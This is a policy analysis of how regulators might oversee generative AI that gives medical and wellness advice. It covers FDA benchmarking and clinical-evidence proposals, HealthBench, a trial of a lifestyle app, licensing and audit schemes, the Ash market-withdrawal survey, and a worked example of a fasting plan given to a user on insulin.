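According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA's view is that an answer can become more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even without words like "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" does not necessarily make it less directive. The agency is also considering whether tools for patients are riskier than tools for professionals, because patients may be less able to judge an answer's reliability, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The risks include sending too many people to hospital as well as too few.

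The second idea, competency assessment, is modeled on how doctors qualify. No exam covers every patient a doctor will meet, so examiners test core abilities, and doctors then go through supervised practice and later reviews. The FDA would assess the finished product that people use, because its instructions, data retrieval and interface all affect how the underlying model behaves.

Assessment would begin with benchmarking, which means running standard, reusable tests outside clinical use. The FDA lists ten elements in four groups:

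- **Safety:** recognising emergencies, staying within the intended role even when a user tries to manipulate the system, and admitting uncertainty.
- **Clinical proficiency:** medical knowledge, including when a treatment is dangerous; gathering information, including through follow-up questions; calculation; and communication.
- **Generalisability:** consistent answers when users repeat or reword a question, and reliable performance for different groups of people.
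- **Agentic tasks, for systems that carry out several steps themselves:** planning safely, noticing when a tool fails, and stopping for human approval before doing anything irreversible.

Companies would set the scoring rules and pass marks beforehand. The judges could include language models but would have to be independent of the company and the model's developer.

Because benchmarks may not predict performance in real use, the FDA would add clinical confirmation. Innolitics lists five approaches in rising order of rigour:

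1. Test the product on past inputs from real patients.
2. Run it alongside ordinary care with its outputs hidden, which the FDA calls shadow deployment.
3. Have trained actors play patients.
4. Have clinicians judge its handling of real cases.
5. Run a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial.

Not every device would need the fifth. The FDA also asks what to compare a device with. The options include a panel of clinicians and, according to the law firm WSGR, the care people would get without the device, which may be no care at all.

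After launch, the company might repeat the benchmarks at intervals, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. The FDA asks whether such monitoring could justify accepting more uncertainty before launch. Innolitics strongly favours this approach, arguing that studies before sale measure only one fixed version and can bankrupt a company before it earns anything. Innolitics's clients would benefit, but its point about fixed versions is sound. Lenz, a device-regulation specialist, notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that earlier FDA guidance allowed a similar approach, but that the agency has been reluctant to use it in practice.

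Many companies build on a model that another company owns and can change without asking them. The FDA therefore suggests voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master Files". A developer could confidentially give the agency a model's design, training data, known failures, test results and update commitments. Device makers could then refer to the file with the developer's permission. A file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to prove that its own product is safe and effective. The agency acknowledges that developers have little incentive to disclose.

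All of this applies only to medical devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA does not settle which functions are devices, how much evidence each part of the chart requires, or how the chart fits the existing risk classes. Formal policy could be years away, since the FDA published a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance took several more years.

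### What the comments asked for

The agency received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and the advice varied widely. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, health-care providers and device companies all commented.

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want technology companies to answer for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. That argument is at least as strong for wellness advice, where no doctor is involved. The American Medical Association (AMA) has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation, a description that would fit most regulatory schemes.

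An earlier FDA consultation, on monitoring AI devices in use, drew more than 100 comments. MedTech Dive reported that patients wanted stronger reporting after sale, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do it, and device companies wanted the FDA to rely on its existing rules.

The most detailed business response came from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device manufacturers and developers of AI models. It supports the two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples, so that companies with similar products cannot place them differently. It objects to the word "competency", which it thinks implies a general ability like a person's. It would rather test specific tasks, such as recognising when someone needs urgent care, and record where a system is unreliable. It also argues that patient-facing products should not automatically rank as higher risk, because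 a tool that collects points to raise at the next appointment is much less risky than one that recommends changing a medicine today.

The Chamber also warns against abrupt category lines, because manufacturers may design around them instead of reducing the risk. This is a good argument, but it is hard to reconcile with the Chamber's request that the FDA first decide whether each function is legally a device. The line between devices and wellness products is the most abrupt one. A company on one side might face benchmarking, clinical confirmation and monitoring, while a company on the other side has no obligations under device law.

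### The same method for wellness advice

A legislature could apply the FDA's method to wellness products too. The fasting plan directs action because it tells a particular person when to eat. The consequences of a mistake are limited for a healthy user and severe for a user on insulin, so the same text belongs in two places on the two-axis chart. Because the company cannot know in advance who will ask, it would have to test the assistant as though every user might be on insulin, or prove that the assistant reliably finds out whether they are.

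Two benchmark elements bear directly on this failure: knowing when a treatment is dangerous and asking follow-up questions. An assistant could do well on the first by explaining, when a tester asks, that fasting on insulin is risky, but fail the second by never asking a user who wants to lose weight whether they take insulin.

Actors posing as users would work well for clinical confirmation of wellness advice. An actor could request a weight-loss plan, connect records that list insulin, and mention the drug only if the assistant asked. Shadow deployment would be less useful because it runs the assistant alongside existing care, and someone consulting an assistant at home is usually receiving no other care for the same problem. Reviewing samples of real conversations would show how often the assistant overlooks a medicine, which nobody outside the companies can now measure. Clinicians would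 have to read private chats about weight and health, so the company would need users' permission or a reliable way to remove identifying details.

Lenz notes that the FDA does not explain how a company should define what its device is supposed to do, and pass marks have to come from that definition. This gap would matter even more for wellness. Nutrition experts would readily agree that nobody should start a 16-hour fast on an unchanged dose of insulin, but they would agree less readily on the best diet for a healthy adult. A wellness standard could therefore list dangerous answers much more easily than ideal ones.

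A company could also make its product easier to test. Innolitics describes the diabetes software that the FDA cleared for UpDoc as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. A wellness company could similarly use the model for conversation and have an ordinary program check the medication list before any diet plan goes out. The company would still have to test whether the model passes every diet request to the program, but the check would always give the same result for the same input.

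### Tiers and labels that already exist

Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service, published an evidence standards framework for digital health products in 2018 and revised it in 2022. The current version has three tiers. Tier A covers systems that save staff time or money without directly affecting patients' health. Tier B covers tools that help people manage their own health, including general health promotion, and tier C covers tools that diagnose, treat or guide care. NICE asks for studies of effectiveness mainly in tier C.

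Under this scheme, the fasting plan for healthy people would probably fall in tier B and the diabetes version in tier C. The 2019 edition put software for changing eating, exercise or sleep habits in a higher tier, where NICE wanted at least good comparative studies. The framework is for products the health service might buy, so a company selling directly to the public can ignore it.

ISO/TS 82304-2, a 2021 technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization, applies to consumer products and provides a quality label for health and wellness apps that resembles a refrigerator's energy label. An assessor works through about 80 questions on whether the app is healthy and safe, easy to use, secure with data and robustly built, and the label shows a grade for each area and an overall grade. Unlike the EU's health-data label, it covers health benefits and risks. But the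 assessor judges the app as a whole, which is easier when the content is fixed than when a model writes a new answer for every user. A good overall grade could also distract users from a poor safety grade.

Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik want safety standards specific to health chatbots under the EU's General Product Safety Regulation. Companies would have to show that their products perform well enough on clinically relevant benchmarks. This duty would apply to any system that gives personalised health guidance, whatever purpose its maker declares. They also want consumer law to treat it as misleading to imply, without adequate validation, that personalised health outputs are clinically reliable.

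| Scheme | Does it cover wellness products? | Main proof | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA discussion paper | No | Benchmarks, then clinical confirmation, scaled to risk | No |
| NICE framework | Yes, if the health service might buy them | Depends on the tier | No, but it informs buyers |
| ISO/TS 82304-2 | Yes | An assessment of the app against set questions | No |
| Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik's proposal | Yes, if they give personalised health guidance | Clinically relevant benchmarks | It would support a binding safety law |

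The proposal for Europe fits the fasting plan best because it focuses on what the software does. But the two scholars leave the hard part to others, which is deciding which benchmarks to use and what score is good enough. European product standards are also normally voluntary. If a company follows one, its product is presumed safe, and a company that does not may try to prove safety in another way. Even so, a standard would give authorities the agreed measure of good advice that they now lack.

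### HealthBench and company-built benchmarks

The best-known benchmark for health answers is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in May 2025. Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik list it as the evaluation approach that distinguishes ChatGPT Health from ordinary ChatGPT. It contains 5,000 realistic conversations, each with its own marking criteria. In total, 262 doctors who had practised in 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria, each of which adds or subtracts up to ten points. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the answer's net points divided by the maximum it could earn. In the original test, OpenAI's o3 scored 60% and its older GPT-4o scored 32%.

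Suppose an answer to a question about fasting could earn ten points for asking about medicines, five for explaining the eating schedule and five for suggesting a gentle start. An answer that did everything except ask about medicines would score 50%. If the doctors had also set a ten-point penalty for recommending a fast without asking, the same answer would score zero. So the choice of criteria largely determines whether an answer with a dangerous omission gets an average score or fails.

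OpenAI published HealthBench's conversations and criteria, so outsiders can run the test on any model and challenge the marking. One of the test's seven themes is whether a model seeks missing context, which the insulin version requires. OpenAI also compared GPT-4.1's marking with doctors' judgements and found that it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another.

The benchmark's average score over 5,000 conversations can rise while a rare, dangerous mistake persists. The benchmark mostly tests a model's replies to written conversations, not a finished product that has to retrieve a medication list from someone's records. It does not measure what people do with the answers. Its conversations are also public, and the FDA notes that public benchmarks can leak into training data, become too easy, or fail to represent real use.

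OpenAI chose HealthBench's conversations, commissioned its criteria and supplied its judge. The FDA wants judges, including language models, to be independent of both the company being tested and the model's developer, so HealthBench would not meet that condition as evidence for OpenAI's own products. It could still be useful if an outside body kept a secret set of new conversations, chose a different judge and tested the product people actually use. The FDA asks whether qualified third parties could hold such private test sets.

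### A trial of lifestyle software

Researchers have already tested lifestyle software in a randomised trial. *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program* (Mathioudakis et al., 2025) compared an app with human coaches for people with prediabetes, whose blood sugar is high but not yet in the diabetic range. The US Diabetes Prevention Program coaches such people on diet and exercise. In the trial that established it, published in 2002, lifestyle coaching cut new cases of diabetes by 58% compared with a placebo.

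The team randomly assigned 368 overweight or obese adults with prediabetes to one of two year-long programmes. One group had remote sessions with human coaches. The other had an app that sent personalised prompts about weight, diet and exercise, using data from the phone and a connected scale, with no human coach. To count as a success, a participant had to keep their average blood sugar (HbA1c) below the threshold for diabetes and also reach at least one further target:

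- lose 5% of their body weight;
- lose 4% and exercise for at least 150 minutes a week; or
- lower their HbA1c by at least 0.2 percentage points.

After 12 months, 31.7% of the app group and 31.9% of the coached group had succeeded. The researchers had decided in advance to count the app as no worse if they ruled out a shortfall of more than 15 percentage points, and the data ruled out one of more than about 8. People were also more likely to start the app programme than the coached one (93.4% against 82.7%) and to finish it (63.9% against 50.3%).

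The result is good evidence that this app can stand in for remote coaching, but a 15-point margin is generous when only about a third of either group succeeds. The trial also had no untreated group, so it relies on earlier research to show that the coaching works. Because the app did one job for a defined set of users and was not a general conversational assistant, the trial provides little evidence about whether ChatGPT's fasting plans help anyone. But a company that advertises a weight-loss coach could run the same kind of trial, since weight, blood sugar and exercise are all measurable.

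### Objections to requiring proof

Companies replace their models every few months, while the diabetes trial followed each participant for a year, so a trial of a general assistant could easily finish after the model it tested had been replaced. To keep pace, a company could run automated safety tests before every update and hold the update back if it fails, repeat studies of users' decisions after a major redesign, and run trials only for claims of benefit. But good benchmark scores cannot show that an old trial's result still holds for a new model. The FDA already lets device makers describe planned changes in advance and make them without a new submission, but Hall Render doubts that companies can fully specify how generative AI will change.

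Nobody can test every use of a general-purpose assistant, but a safety standard for wellness advice does not need to cover them all. In the study of vegetarian and vegan diet advice, all the potentially unsafe answers came from about a quarter of the questions. Tests on insulin, pregnancy, kidney disease, eating disorders and high-dose supplements would cover many of the known dangers. This list would miss new dangers, such as another harmful substitute for table salt, so it would need regular additions based on monitoring.

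The cost of trials is a serious objection for small companies. A start-up that makes an AI sleep coach may not survive a year-long trial, and people who would have benefited from the product would lose out. Most safety tests cost much less than trials, and companies could share a common set. The law could require trials only from companies that advertise a benefit, and require more monitoring of products with millions of users.

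Diet books do not have to be tested, and in Florida an unlicensed coach may sell a healthy client a fasting plan. Holding software to a higher standard looks unfair, especially if it gives better advice. This objection is persuasive for general information, which a duty to test should probably exempt. It is weaker for personalised recommendations. A book is not tailored to its buyer's medical records, and a coach's mistake affects a few dozen clients, whereas the same flaw in an assistant can reach everyone on insulin who asks it for a diet. Human coaches can also do some of the checking without being legally required to, as Heather Del Castillo did in Florida with her intake form.

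## Oversight: who could supervise wellness advice, and with what powers

A safety test for fasting plans protects people only if some authority can demand the results and act on them. No authority now has that job for wellness advice. The main proposals for creating such an authority differ on which products to cover, whether to act before or after someone is hurt, who should decide, and what users would lose.

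| Proposal | Products covered | When the check comes | Who decides | Likely cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broader FDA enforcement | Those the FDA can show have a medical purpose | Before sale | The FDA, then the courts | Delays, and some products withdrawn |
| Presumed medical purpose in the EU | Software that turns clinical data into personal guidance | Before sale | Notified bodies and national authorities | Delays, and companies that skip Europe |
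| A clinician-style licence | Software that does a clinician's work | Before use, then after complaints | A licensing board | Slower access and narrower answers |
| Registration, incident reports and audits | Any assistant that gives personalised wellness advice | Mostly after harm | A regulator and auditors | Small, apart from some privacy |
| Publicly run assistants | The government's own service | Before launch, if the government tests it | The government | Taxes, and political influence on answers |
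| No device oversight | None | After harm | Courts and consumer-protection agencies | Users bear most of the risk |

### Using the FDA's present powers more broadly

The quickest option, which needs no new law, is for the FDA to treat more assistants as devices, as Martin and Peile urge, and require review before sale. It has done something similar with a consumer product before. *Striking a Balance* (Perakslis, Nolen and colleagues, 2025) describes the warning letter that led Owlet to stop selling its Smart Sock, which tracked a baby's heart rate and blood oxygen. The FDA sent the letter in 2021 and authorised a new version in 2023, so parents lost a popular product for a while but later got one that the agency had examined.

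The FDA would find an AI assistant harder to regulate than a sock with a sensor. The statute excludes software whose only purpose is wellness, and for everything else the agency has to prove a medical purpose product by product. Since 2024, courts have also stopped deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the agency's authority even over software capable of a doctor's duties. A company that sells diet coaching would have stronger grounds to challenge that authority.

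The current government also shows little interest in such cases. The FDA belongs to the health department, whose secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told a summit in September 2026 that AI would free Americans from "medical tyranny" by letting them check their doctors' advice. Perrone (2026), in *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts*, quotes the bioethicist Zeke Emanuel's reply that AI draws on the medical literature, so users are getting medical expertise from it. A department spokesperson said Kennedy wants people to use AI to make better decisions with their doctors. Randi Seigel, the health-care lawyer, told Horowitz that the FDA may eventually take a larger role in generative AI, but that it is too early to know what the rules will be.

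### Presuming a medical purpose in Europe

Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik would change the legal category instead of asking a regulator to interpret it more broadly. They want the European Commission to presume that software has a medical purpose if it processes clinical-grade health data and produces personalised health guidance. A company could rebut the presumption by proving that its product has no such purpose.

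The Commission probably cannot introduce a presumption that overrides the maker's own statements just by clarifying the existing rules. After *Diagramm Halbach*, that would need an amendment, which legislators could make now because the Commission's proposal to revise the regulation is already before them.

The second route is Annex XVI of the regulation, which applies device rules to products with no intended medical purpose, such as coloured contact lenses, dermal fillers and liposuction equipment. The Commission can add a group if its products resemble medical devices in their characteristics and risks. An assistant's diet plan can match a diabetes app's word for word, so the resemblance is easy to argue. Makers of Annex XVI products have to prove safety and performance but not a health benefit, which also suits wellness advice. However, the list contains only physical products, and the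 Commission took more than five years after the regulation's adoption to issue the specifications that brought the first groups under device rules.

The third route is Annex III of the AI Act, the separate list of high-risk uses. The Commission can add uses only within areas the list already names, such as education, employment and access to essential services. Advice on diet and exercise fits none of these areas well, so legislators might have to create a new one. Despite the "high-risk" name, this would be the mildest of the three routes, because companies with listed uses usually assess their own systems, then register them in an EU database and report serious incidents.

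All three routes share a problem if they apply only to products that use clinical data. A company could avoid the rule by disconnecting its assistant from medical records while keeping the connection to the watch. The assistant would then lose access to the medication list, which would make it less safe. Covering any personalised advice on diet or exercise would close that gap, but it would also bring every calorie counter under the rule.

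Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik are especially worried about people who lack a doctor. Someone with good access to care can use a chatbot before an appointment, where the doctor may catch its mistakes, but someone without access may use it instead of seeing a doctor. They therefore want safety reviews to examine effects on different groups. The same fact also supports looser rules, since people without a doctor would lose the most if strict rules kept the product out of Europe.

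### Licensing software like a clinician

Some doctors think chatbots are already breaking medical licensing laws, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, health-policy scholars Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) would prefer to license the software itself. Their starting point is that the FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow tasks, while doctors already use language models to support diagnosis and treatment.

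Bergman, interviewed alongside Bressman by Penn LDI, describes how licensing might work for a model that provides primary care at a rural clinic that has lost its doctors:

1. The model takes the three-part US medical licensing exam and any relevant specialist exams, and has to match or beat the median recent human candidate.
2. It works in the clinic under supervision, as a newly qualified doctor does, while clinicians review its cases.
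3. It receives a licence for a defined scope in that setting, such as taking histories and recommending next steps.

According to Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, "digital boards" would oversee AI systems after licensing. They would take complaints, put systems on probation, require patches or extra guardrails, suspend or revoke licences, and publish a database of disciplined models. The supervising clinician and institution would be liable when a system has a restricted licence or performs a riskier task, while the developer would be liable for lower-risk tasks that the system performs with more autonomy.

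The boards would help wellness users most. Someone who receives a dangerous fasting plan can complain to the company or hire a lawyer, but no body exists to collect such complaints and order a fix. The entry requirements fit wellness advice less well. The Oxford-led study found that a model's exam scores are a poor predictor of how well people do when they use it, and a person asking for a diet at home has no supervising clinician.

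Deciding what a licence should cover is harder. In dietetics, the nearest human profession, states such as Florida let unlicensed people advise healthy clients. Under the same rule, an AI assistant would need a licence to advise some users but not others, and would have to find out which users were healthy. This would give companies a reason to ask about illness and medicines before writing a diet, though it sounds impractical.

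A commentary reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation argues that licensing would probably not remove the need for a central regulator, because somebody would still have to assess a model's particular dangers before release. It also doubts that medical boards could build the necessary expertise in AI. *Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care Delivery* opposes licences for independently practising products and prefers voluntary alternatives to FDA review. However, FDA review of each product may not be able to meet what a hospital executive, quoted by the Harvard health-law centre CHLPI, described as the "pressure to get this stuff into people's hands".

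Licensing can also serve as a way around regulation. The Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by the venture capitalist Joe Lonsdale, drafts model bills for states. Its *Unleashing Clinical AI* (2026) promotes a new category of licensed AI provider so that start-ups need not wait for "multi-year federal device clearances". Its *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) divides systems into informational and autonomous, and conditions into preventive and critical. The act would create a licensing board but require a two-thirds vote for any rule that restricts what AI may do or limits market entry, so four members of a nine-member board could block any such rule.

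A state can license software as a professional service, but the FDA keeps its authority over any software that meets the federal definition of a device.

### Registration, incident reports and audits

Congress or a state could require companies that offer AI wellness advice to register, report injuries and admit auditors, a middle course between device review and no oversight. The United States already regulates some other low-risk health products similarly. Since 2007, supplement makers have had to report serious adverse events, such as a death or a hospital stay, to the FDA within 15 business days. Cosmetics companies have a similar duty under a 2022 law, which also requires them to register their factories, list their products and keep evidence of safety. Neither supplement makers nor cosmetics companies need FDA approval for an ordinary product.

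Registration for wellness assistants could be short. A company would list its product, the model behind it, the data it can read and a person responsible for safety. The regulator would then know which products exist and whom to contact.

Incident reporting would do more, because it would provide some of the missing information about harm. An AI company may be better placed than a supplement maker to learn of injuries, since users sometimes tell the assistant itself. If someone writes "I fainted on the second day of the fast", the company has the complaint alongside the plan and the data behind it. Finding such messages means scanning private conversations, though, and a company might prefer not to look. Under the supplement law, a report is not an admission of fault, which reduces one reason for companies to stay silent.

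Reports would still miss most injuries. The Government Accountability Office found in 2013 that poison centres had received over 1,000 more reports about supplements than the FDA did from 2008 to 2010. So a regulator could treat a cluster of reports as a warning, but not a lack of them as evidence of safety.

Audits would look for failures before anyone reports them. The plaintiff in the Winters suit wants a judge to order something similar for Health in ChatGPT. Auditors could run the tests for insulin, pregnancy and kidney disease on the finished product and repeat them after each major update. The reliability of the audits would depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditors. In Europe, medical-device makers pay the notified bodies that inspect them, and one of these bodies had certified the quality system of PIP, a French company that filled breast implants with industrial silicone.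 A regulator could avoid this conflict of interest by assigning the auditor and collecting a fee from the company.

Chua and colleagues propose a similar but voluntary scheme, an "on-ramp" towards device status. An assistant would first pass benchmarks, then earn a light certification as it added clinical features. The paper cites Germany, where the regulator reviews a health app within three months and can admit it to a 12-month trial. It also cites the British regulator's AI Airlock, a supervised test programme for AI devices. Both schemes are for medical devices, so a company that denies its product has any medical purpose cannot join either.

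Their incentive would be that only assistants on the on-ramp get public reimbursement and connections to patient records. This could work in a country where the health service controls the records, but the incentive would be much weaker in the United States, where patients can send their own records to almost any app.

A common minimum would also address a complaint about fairness. Perakslis and colleagues point out that the FDA regulates an app that claims to detect sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, but not one sold as a sleep-improvement system. They want one approach to evidence across product types and regulators, because drug companies face strict rules on what they tell consumers while technology firms in the same market face few. One of them works for the drug company Pfizer, which would benefit from such a change, but the inconsistency is real.

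### Assistants run by governments

Chua and colleagues also want governments to offer their own assistants. The US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid announced plans in 2025 for tools that check symptoms, help people find care and book appointments. England's National Health Service (NHS) announced an assistant that would also connect to wearable devices and give instant advice on non-urgent problems. Chua and colleagues would require such systems to refer difficult questions to clinicians, and would share liability among developers, providers and health systems. Most of the risk now falls on users. OpenAI's terms, for example, limit its liability to $100 or a year's fees, whichever is greater, though a court might refuse to enforce that limit after a serious injury.

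The three proponents of a public assistant have interests in the proposal. Bettina McMahon runs Healthdirect Australia, a public health-information service that could operate the assistant, and the other two co-founded an AI governance consultancy. They concede that people will keep using commercial assistants for convenience, so a public one would cover only those who choose it.

The first American examples are not encouraging. On 29 September 2026, the same day as Kennedy's speech, the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot billed as answering only from official government sources. *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reports that its developers used Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok, and that it was not yet connected to the services of federal agencies. For *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder (2026), a doctor and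 CBS News correspondent, asked it 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other subjects, and found that it got some things right and others wrong.

Limiting a chatbot to official sources protects users only if those sources are sound. America.gov's health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs, including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC had changed its web page on vaccines and autism to describe the claim that vaccines do not cause autism as unsupported by comprehensive evidence, and CBS News quotes a department spokesperson defending the new text. Large studies have found no link, and leading autism groups dispute the change. An assistant that accurately repeats the new page would mislead parents.

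The operator can also change what the assistant will discuss. The America.gov chatbot at first contradicted President Trump's claim to have won the 2020 election but soon stopped answering some political questions (The Straits Times, *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump*, 2026). It still corrected some of his other claims, and the reason for the change is unclear. A health ministry could withdraw answers about diet or vaccines just as quickly.

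The government's nutrition site, realfood.gov, has nearly the opposite weakness. It uses Grok, a commercial model, to answer questions about food and meal planning. Kyle Diamantas, who later became acting FDA commissioner, publicised the tool. When reporters asked it about the government's own new food pyramid, it gave a mixed verdict, according to STAT News' *We tested the government’s official new AI nutrition tool*. IBTimes UK's *RFK Junior Under Fire After MAHA AI Chatbot Suggests Best Food Options* reports that officials did not answer questions about what safeguards ensure accurate answers. The tool's independence is welcome, but it is a public wellness assistant with no published safety standard.

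A public assistant need not repeat either mistake. A health service with independent clinical guidelines and its own prescription records could check a diet against the medicines a patient currently takes. A government-branded chatbot without those guidelines and records would lack this advantage.

### Leaving wellness tools outside device law

*Chatbots Are Not Medical Devices*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues against any expansion of oversight. Written after the FDA's November 2025 advisory meeting on AI mental-health devices, it warns that regulating tools that offer coping skills and mindfulness exercises would be a mistake. It compares them with Rejoyn and DaylightRx, two apps that the FDA regulates because their makers sell them as treatments for diagnosed conditions. Registered device makers pay $11,423 a year, on top of the costs of evidence, risk management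 and reporting. The article argues that users would pay more or lose cheap help that is available day and night, when millions of Americans cannot find a therapist.

The argument about cost is good, because a small company may earn little from each user. The argument about what the tools do is weaker, because it relies on chatbots not tailoring interventions to the person, and assistants that read medical records do. Two of the results cited to support it are also weaker evidence than they seem. Therabot's 51% reduction in symptoms of depression comes from the trial that used only a waiting list for comparison, and it looks more like treatment than wellness. The makers of Ash, an AI app for stress, grief and relationship problems, found that 72% of users in a 10-week study felt less lonely, but the study had no comparison group, and some people would have felt better anyway.

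The article also relies on companies to raise their own standards, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have consulted mental-health specialists. Such voluntary work matters, but a company can reverse it without telling anyone. OpenAI has already reversed its promise on training data, though it did so more openly.

### What happened when Ash left Britain

Ash is also the best evidence of what users lose when rules push a product off the market. Its maker, Slingshot AI, told the FDA that the app is for general wellness and kept to that description in the United States. Britain has no general wellness policy like the FDA's, and the line between a well-being app and a mental-health device is hard to draw there. In January 2026 Slingshot voluntarily withdrew Ash from the United Kingdom, citing regulatory uncertainty.

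Stamatis, Kruzan and colleagues (2026), in *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)*, surveyed people in Britain who had used Ash in the 90 days before it was withdrawn. They asked where each person had mainly turned for emotional support since.

| Main source of support since the withdrawal | Share of 384 respondents |
|---|---|
| General-purpose AI, such as ChatGPT | 27.1% |
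| None | 26.0% |
| Friends, family or partner | 16.4% |
| Private therapist | 8.1% |
| Other mental-health or well-being apps | 5.5% |
| NHS services | 4.9% |

*The most common answers, from Stamatis and colleagues. The remaining respondents named other sources.*

About 60% said their access to support had worsened. Of those who used general-purpose AI for support, 78% chose it because it was instantly available and 74% because it was cheap or free, while only 19% found it more helpful than the alternatives. Stamatis and colleagues conclude that restricting specialised tools may push people towards general assistants that have fewer safeguards and that regulators do not restrict.

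The survey supports that conclusion only weakly. Only 393 of the 7,415 people invited (5.3%) responded, and they had used Ash more than the others, with a median of ten sessions against two. The survey did not record what they had used before the withdrawal, so some may already have been using ChatGPT. It also did not measure how ill respondents were or include a comparison group in a country where Ash stayed available. Four of the five authors are affiliated with Slingshot, which has an interest in the findings, though they disclose this and report criticism of the app as well as praise.

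Ash left because the company could not tell which rules would apply, so the case is evidence against unclear rules at least as much as strict ones. Its most useful lesson is that rules should cover similar products equally. If Britain had placed the same modest duties on Ash and ChatGPT, the withdrawal would not have moved anyone from a more regulated product to a less regulated one.

### Washington and the states

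No single government in the United States could adopt all of these proposals, because the federal government regulates devices and interstate business, while states license professionals and write most injury law. With Congress inactive, states have moved first. KFF's *Different State Regulatory Approaches Reflect Open Questions About AI Mental Health Tools* (2026) reports that some states restrict AI from providing therapy or being advertised as therapy, while others focus on data protection, disclosure and patient consent. A company with users nationwide may have to follow the strictest rule or build several versions of its product.

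President Trump tried to stop some of these laws with an executive order signed on 11 December 2025. It set up the Justice Department's task force against state AI laws, had the Commerce Department identify burdensome state laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that have them. It also instructed the FTC to explain when a state law that requires changes to truthful outputs conflicts with the federal ban on deception, which led to the policy statement the FTC proposed in July 2026.

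An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The task force has to persuade a judge that a law is unconstitutional or conflicts with federal law, and Congress has so far been unwilling to block state AI laws itself. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The order calls for federal legislation to replace state rules but would exempt child-safety laws, so state rules on wellness advice to adults would be more at risk.

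Registration and a duty to check the medication list would both be easier for a state to defend than a rule about what assistants say. Reporting duties would be harder to defend than the first two but easier than the third, because the order's objections also cover laws that unconstitutionally compel companies to disclose or report information.

Several bills pending in Congress in late 2026 cover parts of the subject. The Healthy Technology Act would let AI prescribe medicines if a state authorised it and the FDA had cleared or approved the system. That bill, Senator Cassidy's privacy bill and the CHATBOT Act would all leave wellness advice unchecked, and all three will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

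Regulating AI assistants as medical devices could weaken state protections for users. Federal device law bars states from imposing requirements that differ from the FDA's. In 2008 the Supreme Court relied on that law to block injury claims over a heart catheter that had passed the agency's strictest review. Most devices go through a lighter review, which usually leaves such claims intact. But a user injured by an assistant that had passed the strictest review might find it harder to sue than a user injured by one the FDA had never examined.

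### The fasting plan under each proposal

| Proposal | Healthy version | Diabetes version | Insulin version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broader FDA enforcement | Not covered | Covered if the FDA proves a medical purpose | Covered only if reading the records counts as evidence of one |
| EU presumption or Annex XVI | Covered, because the plan uses lab results | Covered | Covered; testing before sale should find the failure |
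| AI Act, Annex III | Covered, with self-assessment | Covered | Covered; a serious injury must be reported |
| Clinician-style licence | Probably not needed | Needed | Needed, if the assistant asks about illness or reads the list |
| Registration, reports and audits | Covered, at little cost | Covered | An audit may find the failure; otherwise a report follows the injury |
| Public assistant | Helps only people who choose it | Same | Could catch the failure if it checks prescriptions |
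| No device oversight | Not covered | Not covered | Courts or the FTC may act afterwards |

The healthy version shows how each proposal would burden a user who has nothing wrong. Under the European presumption, a company would need certification to give advice that a magazine could print. Registration and occasional audits would hardly affect this user. Broader FDA enforcement would not burden the healthy user directly, but a company worried about the other two versions might stop offering diet plans to anyone.

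In the diabetes version, the user has stated the disease, so any regime that tests conversations could check whether the assistant adapts the plan. A licensing board could make adapting the plan a condition of practice. The FDA would first have to establish that the assistant is intended for medical use, and people would keep receiving such plans while it did so.

Only a check before the fasting plan goes out can prevent the injury to the user on insulin. The presumption and Annex XVI provide that check. A licence does too if the examiners test the assistant with connected records as well as exam questions, and so does an audit if it happens before this user asks. Incident reporting comes too late for the first person in hospital, but it could protect the next one, provided the regulator can order the company to suspend fasting plans until it has fixed the fault.
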